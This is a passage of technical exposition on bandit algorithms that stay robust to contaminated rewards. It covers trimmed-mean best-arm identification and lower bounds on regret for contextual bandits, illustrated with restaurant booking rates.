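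One algorithm samples all remaining arms and drops those that are clearly worse. The other compares the leader with the arm whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's most and pulls whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the two intervals no longer overlap. Both algorithms first pull each arm at least (2/a²) ln(1/δ) times, where a is the share trimmed at each end and δ is the permitted error probability. For δ = 5%, this is about 2,400 pulls per arm at a = 5% and 60,000 at a = 1%. Mukherjee and colleagues report that both algorithms outperform existing methods on synthetic data, content recommendations and drug tests.

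### When the best arm depends on the visitor

In an ordinary bandit, a large enough gap prevents linear regret. This may not be true in a contextual bandit, where each restaurant's booking rate depends on features of the visitor. Some visitors may be almost indifferent between two restaurants, and contamination can hide which one they prefer.

Suppose the site knows a feature z of each visitor, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. In one version of the problem, the noodle bar's booking rate exceeds the pizzeria's by z − τ, and in the other by z + τ, where τ is again α/(1−α). Each restaurant's rate differs by only τ between the two versions, so contamination can make the data identical in both. For a visitor with z between −τ and τ, the best choice depends on which version is true, and the site cannot find out.

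Averaged over visitors, any algorithm loses at least τ²/2 bookings per visit in one of the two versions. That is about 51 bookings per million visits at α = 1% and 1,390 at α = 5%. The total loss grows in proportion to T, even though most visitors have a clear preference. If every visitor had z = 0, the loss would be at least τ/2 per visit, or about 5,000 bookings per million visits at α = 1%.

With heavier tails, contamination can hide larger differences, so the linear term is larger. If the rewards' variance is at most 1 and nothing else is restricted, 1% contamination can hide a difference of 0.1 for each restaurant. The same calculation gives a loss of about 0.005 per visit for evenly spread visitors, roughly 100 times as much as for bookings.
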